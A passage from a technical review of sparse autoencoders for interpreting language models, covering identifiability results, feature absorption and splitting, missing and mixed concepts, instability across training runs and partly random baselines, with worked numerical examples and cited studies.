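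If the autoencoder has too few latents to use three for these concepts, it can keep only the merged one. It then rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5 on 2% of the texts, or 0.01 on average over all texts. Those 2% are the only texts a researcher could use to tell which of the two concepts a latent tracks. The same problem arises with any two concepts that usually agree, such as "this answer is correct" and "the model would have given this answer anyway".

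These calculations identify the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training can stop at a worse one, and runs that start from different random weights often end with different dictionaries. Still, the absorption researchers observe in real models follows the same logic, because a latent that covers two properties avoids the penalty for activating a second one.

### What would make the solution unique

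A problem is identifiable if the data and the objective allow only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as listing the latents in a different order. Without an assumption like sparsity, the features behind a set of activations are not identifiable. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the reason in one line of algebra. Suppose an activation y equals Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions and z lists the strengths. Then for any invertible matrix M,

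y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the directions in AM, with the strengths M⁻¹z, produce exactly the same activation. The activations alone can't tell us which description is right.

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues published a general result of this kind about disentanglement, the attempt to learn the separate factors behind some data, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture. As *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, an unsupervised method can learn these factors, but only if its built-in assumptions match the structure of the data. Sparse autoencoders assume sparsity, and several groups have tried to work out when that assumption is enough.

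Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified autoencoder with shared encoder and decoder weights and no offsets. They show that it can misread an activation even if it has learned the right directions. One of their examples is the clock face from the first section. Suppose the true strengths of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In each reading, the other two features subtract half of their own strength:

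- A: 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3
- B: 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0
- C: 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0

Two of the three features vanish, and the third has less than half its true strength.

Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear as the chance of any feature being present approaches zero. Almost no activation then contains more than one feature, so features rarely interfere with each other's readings. In that limit the correct dictionary has the lowest possible loss, and no other dictionary matches it if there are exactly as many latents as features. Practice is far from this limit, since autoencoders often use dozens of latents on a single token.

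Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features at once and need more conditions in return:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature is not too weak, on average, when it is present.
- The feature directions are nearly at right angles to each other.
- Features rarely occur together. For any two features, take the share of one feature's occurrences in which the other is also present. This share has to be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

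Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the features are identifiable up to a small error, except for their order, their scale and whether one feature is split into several. They also prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm recovers all the features from such data. In a simulation with 256 features, for which 1/√n is about 6%, the proportion of features that the algorithm recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that limit.

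The last condition is very hard for language data to meet. With 10,000 features, any two would have to share far less than 1% of their occurrences. If a model has one feature for "cat" and another for "animal", every text with the first also has the second, so they share 100% of the occurrences of "cat". The share is also 100% for "legal" and "formal" in the first example above. Those two separate features violate the condition, but a merged feature would satisfy it. A theorem that guarantees a unique solution for such data would therefore guarantee the merged feature, which does not help someone who wants "legal" by itself.

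### Stable results and correct results

Locatello returned to the question in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), which points out that nobody can evaluate whether an autoencoder has recovered the true concepts without access to those concepts. The paper instead measures whether two training runs on the same data produce nearly the same directions and activate nearly the same latents. If the runs disagree, at least one of them has not recovered the true concepts.

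They list three obstacles to such agreement:

- **Opposite directions.** Strengths in most designs can't be negative, so dictionaries often contain both a direction and its opposite. This wastes latents and violates the usual conditions for a unique solution.
- **Overlapping directions.** If directions overlap too much, several short lists of latents can rebuild the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate rival that activates different latents on some inputs. Two autoencoders can thus have identical dictionaries and still disagree about which latents are active.
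- **Simple encoders.** One matrix multiplication followed by a sparsity rule may not find the best short list, as in the TopK example in the previous section.

Nelson and colleagues propose a remedy for each obstacle. They allow negative strengths, add a penalty for overlap, and replace the encoder with one that improves its answer over five steps. On artificial data with independent random directions, two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder had only about 11% overlap in the latents they activated. With all three changes, the overlap was 99.7%. On the language model Pythia-160M, however, runs with all the changes did not agree more than runs with the standard design. The changes also made almost no difference to how well latents matched concepts chosen in advance. All four versions tested scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a standard test of this match.

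Their overlap penalty comes from a condition that researchers can check on a trained autoencoder. Take two activations, pool the latents that are active on either of them, and combine the pooled directions with any strengths z. With D for the dictionary, the condition is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. This means that the combined vector must be about as long as the list of strengths. The three clock-face directions fail completely when they are pooled, because at equal strengths they cancel to zero. If the condition holds, the reconstruction error is low and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then two runs must nearly agree. The requirement of varied combinations rules out any two latents that always occur together.

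| Condition | Who uses it | Can researchers check it on a real model? |
|---|---|---|
| Very few features are present at once | Cui and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | No, they can only count active latents |
| Features rarely occur together | Chen and colleagues | Only for concepts that they have labelled |
| Feature directions are nearly at right angles | Chen and colleagues | Only for the directions the autoencoder has learned |
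| Latents that are active together overlap little | Nelson and colleagues | Yes |
| No two latents always occur together | Nelson and colleagues | Yes |
| Reconstruction error is low | Nelson and colleagues | Yes |

Researchers can mostly check only the conditions about latents, not those about the model's own features. A merged latent for "legal and formal" could pass every check in the lower half of the table. The checks can show that a dictionary is stable, but a stable dictionary can leave out the same concept every time.

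Before training or downloading a sparse autoencoder, a researcher with labelled texts can count how often their concept occurs together with other concepts they can name. If the labels "legal" and "formal" agree on 98% of the texts, there is good reason to expect difficulty separating the two concepts.

### What each design can pick out

A concept may be clearly present in the activations but have the wrong shape for a given type of latent. Hindupur and colleagues study the region of activation space where a latent is active and what that region implies about the concepts the latent can isolate.

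A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds some threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. That works for a concept that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, but there is evidence that some features depend on magnitude. Suppose a strength of 1 along some direction means one thing and a strength of 3 means another. Any such latent that is active at strength 1 is also active at strength 0 or strength 3, so no single latent can isolate the first meaning.

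In a TopK autoencoder, a latent is active only if its score ranks high enough among all the latents. If we ignore offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so TopK separates concepts by the activation's angle, not its length. TopK also uses a fixed number of latents per activation, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, but concepts in language models apparently vary in dimension. Hindupur and colleagues cite work in which truth has a single direction, while the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions.

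| Design | How it separates concepts | Can it adapt to concepts with different numbers of dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | By a flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | By angle | No |

To test this account, Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE that allows for curved boundaries and differing dimensions. They report that it found concepts the other designs missed. They conclude that no single design is best for everything, and that switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others. Failing to find a concept in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. But choosing the right design in advance would require knowing how the model stores the concept, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

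### Too few active latents

If L0 is lower than the number of features present, mixing features lowers the reconstruction error, although researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference.

We can see why by changing the earlier example. Suppose most texts are neither legal nor formal. Of those that have at least one of the properties, 80% have only one and 20% have both. Suppose also that a TopK autoencoder can use only one latent for each text. With the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared error is 0 for texts with one property and 1 for texts with both, so the average over these texts is 0.2. If we tilt each direction by 10 degrees towards the other, the error rises from 0 to 0.03 for texts with one property but falls from 1 to 0.66 for texts with both, and the average drops to about 0.16. The tilted dictionary has the lower loss, although its "legal" latent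 now contains a bit of "formal" and its "formal" latent a bit of "legal".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that training moves towards such mixtures. They made artificial activations with five features, of which two were present on average, and started an autoencoder at the correct solution. With L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2, training moved it away from that solution. One of the features tended to occur together with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of it. When they reversed the correlation, this component was negative. Since most topics in ordinary text are unrelated, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

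A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder learned every feature correctly. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had latents that mixed features together, and its mean squared error was 2.73. An autoencoder that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by their reconstruction at a given L0, and by that measure they would have rejected the one built from the true features.

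Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but less of it. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. The artificial features were all at right angles, with twice as many dimensions as features, so correlation between features and a tight limit on L0 were enough to cause the failure without superposition.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose finding a suitable L0 by measuring how far activations lie along the latents' directions. Most latents should be inactive on any given activation, and if they are pure, the activation should barely lie along their directions. Mixed latents contain pieces of many features, so arbitrary activations lie further along their directions. In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, it indicated roughly the L0 at which probes on the latents worked best. This agreement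 is only indirect support, because nobody knows the true L0 of a real model. If the measure is right, most autoencoders in common use have too low an L0.

### Trained autoencoders against partly random ones

The autoencoders in *Sparse but Wrong* succeeded at the right L0, but the data had enough dimensions to keep its features apart. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to superposition, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features had random directions and occurred independently, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

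Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 for one that reconstructs activations perfectly. They measured recovery by comparing each true feature with the most similar decoder direction.

| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
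|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The explained variance was about 0.67 for the three designs that failed on equally common features, and about 0.71 for all four designs when frequencies varied. Many researchers would consider these values reasonably good. Yet when features were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, where a match required a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because its strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

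When feature frequencies varied, from about three in a million activations to six in a hundred, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. This is consistent with the loss, because a feature that rarely occurs contributes very little to the average error. An autoencoder may therefore miss a chosen concept that is rare in its training text. The artificial data lack the correlations of real text, but Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ranking on a separate benchmark that includes them, with TopK again recovering features best.

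There is no list of true features for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but their cosine similarity with their starting values has to stay at 0.8 or above. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
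- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned real features, a fully trained one should beat these versions easily. Korznikov and colleagues ran the tests on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The results below are for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160 and about 74,000 latents. In the probing tests, a classifier must recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from only one or five latents. In the editing test, researchers change latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

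| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Latents from the soft-frozen version were also about as easy to describe as those from the fully trained version. Using only a latent's description, a language model predicted with 88% accuracy whether a passage activated the latent, compared with 90% for the fully trained version.

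Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across all models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Some of the differences that were not significant may also be real, since three training runs for each version may be too few to detect them.

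The "random" baselines are also partly trained. Two of the three have a fully trained encoder, which decides when a latent is active. The probing and description tests depend only on when and how strongly latents are active, so these baselines had learned much of what the tests measure. In the soft-frozen decoder, the cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point. However, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

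The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for detecting a concept because its latents respond to random directions. Only about 30% of them had a description accuracy above 70%, so training makes latents easier to describe. But the best single latent for a concept reached an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.72 for a fully trained autoencoder. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

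Anyone who finds a latent that seems to match a chosen concept can check it by running the same search on a partly random autoencoder. If that search finds an equally good match, the first match is weak evidence of what the trained autoencoder has learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend such comparisons for every new design. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

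### Solving for each activation from scratch

Barin-Pacela and colleagues defend sparsity but blame the way autoencoders apply it. Classical sparse coding runs a separate search for each activation instead of using an encoder that works in a single pass. The search starts with every strength at zero and adjusts the strengths step by step until they rebuild the activation with a small L1 penalty.

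In the clock-face example from Cui and colleagues, the true strengths of A, B and C were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder found only A, at 0.3. A search using the same three directions would find A at 0.4 and B at 0.2, which rebuilds the activation exactly. It would still miss C, because changing all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also quantify the advantage of searches over linear methods mentioned in the first section. For a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, they calculate that a search needs roughly 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. Many language models have activations whose dimension lies between these two figures. On this view, even a linear probe trained with labels can fail under superposition, particularly on combinations of concepts missing from its training data.

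One experiment used artificial concepts. For example, the training data might contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. A classifier for concept 1 can then do well in training by tracking concept 2. This shortcut fails when the test data contain concept 1 with concept 3.

When the search used the true directions, a classifier using its results was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the problem is solvable in principle. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a sparse autoencoder's learned directions and replaced only its encoder with a search, recovery hardly improved. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and no search can make up for that. The paper's main finding is that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck.

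They also tried a classical method that learns a dictionary by alternating between finding strengths and adjusting directions. With up to about 500 concepts, it beat a linear probe on new combinations, with 92% accuracy against 83%. With 10,000 concepts, it failed too. The correlation between the concepts it found and the true ones dropped to about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

On real language models the gains were small. Probes on the strengths from the classical method were compared with probes on autoencoder latents and on raw activations, using eight text classification datasets:

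| Model | Classical dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

These datasets do not hold back combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether the advantage on new combinations carries over to real text.

In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery started to work when the number of dimensions reached about 2k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. With 20 of 3,200 features active, this comes to about 200 dimensions, twice as many as in the synthetic test in *Sanity Checks*. That test may therefore have had too few dimensions for any method to read every activation correctly. This can't fully explain the failures, though, because TopK found nearly all the directions when the features were equally common.

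Better dictionary learning could help with features that current autoencoders miss because their training gets stuck or their encoders are too simple. It would not separate "legal" from "formal", because the classical method also minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. One merged latent, with a penalty of 1.41, still gives a lower loss than two separate ones, with a penalty of 2, so a more powerful algorithm would only find the merged latent more reliably. Separating the two concepts requires information that this loss does not contain, such as labels.

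## How a concept is split, absorbed or missed in trained dictionaries

The faulty latents in the previous section came mostly from small examples and artificial data, but researchers have found similar faults in autoencoders trained on the activations of real language models. These faults have different causes, and a change that reduces one fault often makes another worse.

### Splitting

A small dictionary may have one latent for a broad concept, while a larger dictionary has several latents for parts of that concept. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of their dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data with ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents, one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. With more latents, the autoencoder can fit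 a direction to each part, so one active latent reconstructs the activation more accurately.

A split concept is easy to recover if it has only a few parts. *A is for Absorption* describes an autoencoder with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Someone looking for "starts with L" can use both. To find such cases, the team trained probes on only the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a letter as split if an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.)

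Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts, like the latent for "legal and formal" in the previous section. An autoencoder with nine latents for three colours and three shapes can use one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent then has to be active at a time, but none of them represents "blue" on its own.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 Small. They trained a second, much smaller autoencoder to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions of the first from about four parts. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, "German" and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, while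 guessing would be right 20% of the time.

A second autoencoder can therefore recover a broad concept that the first one spread over specific latents. But the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size suits every purpose and recommend trying several. For a chosen concept, that means searching several dictionaries and using labelled examples to find the best match.

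### Absorption

In absorption, a latent seems to cover a whole concept but does not activate on some instances of it. Suppose 100 texts mention an animal, and in 95 of them the animal is a dog. The model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1) for the 95 texts about dogs and (1, 0) for the other five.

If the two concepts have separate latents, five texts activate one latent and 95 activate two, which gives an average L0 of (5 × 1 + 95 × 2)/100 = 1.95. Every activation has strength 1, so the average L1 is also 1.95.

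Now suppose the "dog" latent points halfway between the two directions, like the merged latent in the previous section, and reconstructs (1, 1) alone with an activation of 1.41. The encoder for the "animal" latent subtracts the dog coordinate from the animal coordinate, so it scores a text about dogs 1 − 1 = 0. Each text activates one latent, and the average L1 is (5 × 1 + 95 × 1.41)/100 = 1.39.

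| | Separate latents | "Dog" latent absorbs "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Average L1 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Texts that activate the "animal" latent | 100 | 5 |

Every text that activates the "animal" latent mentions an animal, so a person who reads those texts would probably accept the name. But the latent doesn't activate on 95 of the 100 texts that mention an animal.

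If only five of the 100 texts were about dogs, absorption would lower the L0 from 1.05 to 1.00, and the "animal" latent would still be active on 95 texts. But a broad concept usually has many special cases, and absorption into each one can stop the "animal" latent from activating on a few more texts.

Absorption can occur even when the child concept sometimes appears without its parent. In one of the artificial tests in *A is for Absorption*, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent's latent was active at about two-thirds of its usual strength, which the team calls partial absorption.

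The team looked for absorption in a real model using a concept with clear labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained linear probes to predict the letter from the activation at the word. They then searched for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

One autoencoder had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the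 probe's direction.

Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. When the team first took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed information and that the main latent did not fire because of a fault in the dictionary.

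The team found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Some repairs change the structure of the dictionary, such as the Matryoshka design and *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn a hierarchy of latents. A simpler repair is to allow more active latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They followed a latent for the prefix "a":

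| Prefix | Share detected with 512 latents | Share detected with 2,048 latents |
|---|---|---|
| "ab" | 96% | 24% |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% |

The larger dictionary had separate latents for these three prefixes. A general latent for "a" returned in even larger dictionaries, which also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest ones, the drop disappeared.

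This result makes sense for TopK autoencoders, because using fewer than k latents does not lower their loss. Absorbing a parent helps only if k is too small to represent everything in the text. An L1 penalty, by contrast, rewards absorption however many latents are active. The result may not hold for ordinary language models, where Gemma Scope's first-letter latents became less precise as L0 rose.

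### Missing and mixed concepts

A dictionary may have no good latent for a concept. Measuring how often this happens requires a list of features that the model is known to represent, and the Othello model from the first section provides one. Each of the board's 64 squares can be empty, hold one's own piece or hold the opponent's, which makes 192 possible features.

In an early experiment on a small model of this kind, linear probes detected 180 of the 192 features with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) A sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents, trained on activations from the same layer, had a latent with an AUC above 0.9 for only 9 of those 180. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is easier than tracking who owns a piece that can change sides.

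Using an earlier layer and separate weights for the encoder and decoder later raised the number to 33, so the set-up caused part of the failure. The Othello model was also weak, with a 5% error rate in predicting legal moves, but another group reported very similar results with a more accurate model.

The autoencoder found few of the patterns on the list, but many latents that failed this test still had clear meanings. One was most active when five neighbouring squares in a line all held white pieces. As in the "blue square" example, using one latent for the whole line requires fewer active latents than using a separate latent for each square.

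Some concepts are missing because the dictionary is too small. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that duplicates information already there makes the reconstruction worse, because that information is then counted twice.

One study compared dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.70 on inputs that did not activate this latent and 3.29 on inputs that did. The larger autoencoder's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Part of the information about "make sure" was therefore in the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error, so a search of its latents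 would miss that part.

Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts, as they did with the artificial data in the previous section. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features first. Consistent with this, common latents in their experiments were more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries. About 70% of the directions in their dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. This is a higher share than research on splitting would lead us to expect, and it supports using wider dictionaries to find rare concepts. Another remedy is to train on text in which the concept is common, but that requires a new autoencoder.

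An autoencoder with too few latents may also mix a feature that has no latent of its own into the latent of a feature it often appears with. Researchers call this hedging. Suppose feature A has a latent, feature B has none, and B is present in half of the texts that contain A. If A and B are at right angles and the latent points exactly along A, the average squared error on these texts is 0.50. Tilting the latent 32 degrees towards B lowers the error to 0.19.

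Peng and colleagues describe such mixtures as molecules made of simpler features. In their dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Their dictionary of 131,072 had more specific latents for these concepts. Extra latents reduce hedging because B can then have its own latent, but they also give the autoencoder more room to split concepts.

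### Features with several dimensions

A wider dictionary doesn't help if the concept isn't a single direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the names of the months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which months the model predicts. So "month of the year" corresponds to a plane, and each latent can cover only part of it.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many latents such a feature needs. Suppose an activation can lie anywhere on a circle and only one latent can be active. To keep the error below 10% of the activation's length, each latent can cover only about 11 degrees of the circle, so the autoencoder needs 32 latents. For an error below 1%, it needs 315. In general, if the feature has d dimensions and at most k latents can be active,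 with k smaller than d, the number of latents grows at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation and ε is the largest allowed error.

If two latents can be active at once, three directions arranged like the clock hands from the first section can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. But adding more directions can still reduce the L1 penalty. A point at two o'clock needs the latents at twelve and four, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. A separate latent at two o'clock would need a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that such extra directions can lower the loss under an L1 penalty even when the existing ones suffice, but their proof does not cover TopK.

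One proposed repair replaces each direction with a group of directions. The autoencoder keeps the most active groups and sets the rest to zero, and a penalty removes unneeded dimensions from each group. In Mistral-7B, the researchers selected 77 latents of an ordinary autoencoder that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for 28% of the activity of all 77. With the new design, the researchers selected eight groups, and the top two accounted for 67% by a similar measure. One group contained the whole ring of months.

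Dalili and Mahdavi also report less absorption than in ordinary autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In GPT-2, a few coordinates from their groups predicted the members of a family of concepts more accurately. Reconstruction was less accurate, however, and a person looking for "March" still has to find its position within the group.

### Different latents from different runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary depends on its random starting weights by training pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing total similarity, first by encoder direction and then separately by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least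 0.7 for both directions.

Sparse autoencoders trained from different starting weights learn partly different latents. Two runs on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. In a comparison of nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the other eight. The runs differ because the loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and different starting weights lead to different ones.

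Some of the latents that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One was active on common words in formal and legal texts, such as disclaimers and court documents, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.27. A researcher looking for "legal" could have found a promising latent in one run and nothing similar in the other.

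*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the differences between training runs look less serious. It reports that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Most of the unstable latents respond to rare patterns in the form of the text and have little effect individually. Groups of them often cover the same few dimensions in every run, so the runs may only be dividing up the same space differently. This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but less so for someone who wants a single latent for a rare concept.

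In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure how well latents from different training runs agree. If latents change with every run, researchers have to describe them again each time and can't easily replicate each other's findings. Their measure pairs latents across runs and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK autoencoders reached about 0.80 on language model activations.

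This figure is the average similarity across pairs, not the share of latents that recur. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.4, the average would be about 0.80.

The two teams also disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues compared the learned directions with the true ones in artificial data, and TopK scored 0.97 while a standard autoencoder scored 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed with one another more than TopK ones did. The artificial data had only 16 features, and k matched the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

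*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConSDL, a method meant to produce similar dictionaries across runs. Like the classical sparse coding in the previous section, it replaces the encoder with a separate search for each activation. To correct shrinkage, it then recalculates the strengths of the latents the search selects, without the L1 penalty. It also penalises similar directions that are active together.

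With the search alone, 9,767 of the 12,288 latents for Pythia-160M were dead. Recalculating the strengths eliminated the dead latents but left 3,191 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed.

Across two small language models and two image models, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of the six on each measure.

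ConSDL's better agreement didn't make its latents better matches for chosen concepts. On 113 text classification tasks, its best single latents did about as well as those from the strongest other designs. ConSDL also seems to split concepts more finely. For Pythia-160M, a plant latent in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to separate latents for plant species, cultivation and flowers in a larger one. A ReLU autoencoder had a very similar plant latent at both sizes.

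### Choosing a repair

A researcher with labelled examples can often identify the type of failure from the examples that a promising latent misses. If one or two other latents are active on most of them, the concept is probably split. If many narrow latents are each active on a few, and their directions partly align with a probe's, absorption is more likely. If no latent is active on them but a probe can detect the concept in the reconstruction error, the concept is missing from the dictionary. Repeating the search on a dictionary trained from different starting weights shows whether the result depends on those weights.

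The choice of repair matters because the two easiest settings to change, width and L0, each affect several failures at once.

| Change | What it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | Missing concepts and hedging | More splitting, more absorption in Gemma Scope, and less agreement between runs according to Paulo and Belrose |
| More active latents | Absorption and splitting that come from too low an L0 | Less precise first-letter latents in Gemma Scope and less agreement between runs |
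| Longer training | Agreement between runs | More computing power |
| Using several latents together | Splitting | Labels to choose the latents |
| Groups of directions | Features with several dimensions, and absorption | Less accurate reconstruction |
| ConSDL | Agreement between runs | Slower training, finer splitting, and no tests yet on models with billions of parameters |

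## Detecting a known concept: latents against supervised probes

Researchers who have labelled examples of a concept can train a dense probe, which is a linear classifier that reads the whole activation. Alternatively, they can find the latents of an existing autoencoder that best match the labels and classify texts with those. Both methods are supervised, since the second uses the labels to choose latents. Comparing them therefore shows whether latents are a better input for a classifier than the activation itself.

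A dense probe has a weight for each of the several thousand numbers in an activation, so it can easily fit chance patterns in a small or messy set of examples. A classifier with weights for only a few latents is less able to fit such patterns. If those latents stand for meaningful properties, it may also be more accurate on unfamiliar texts. But the encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually leave some out.

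### Choosing latents with labels

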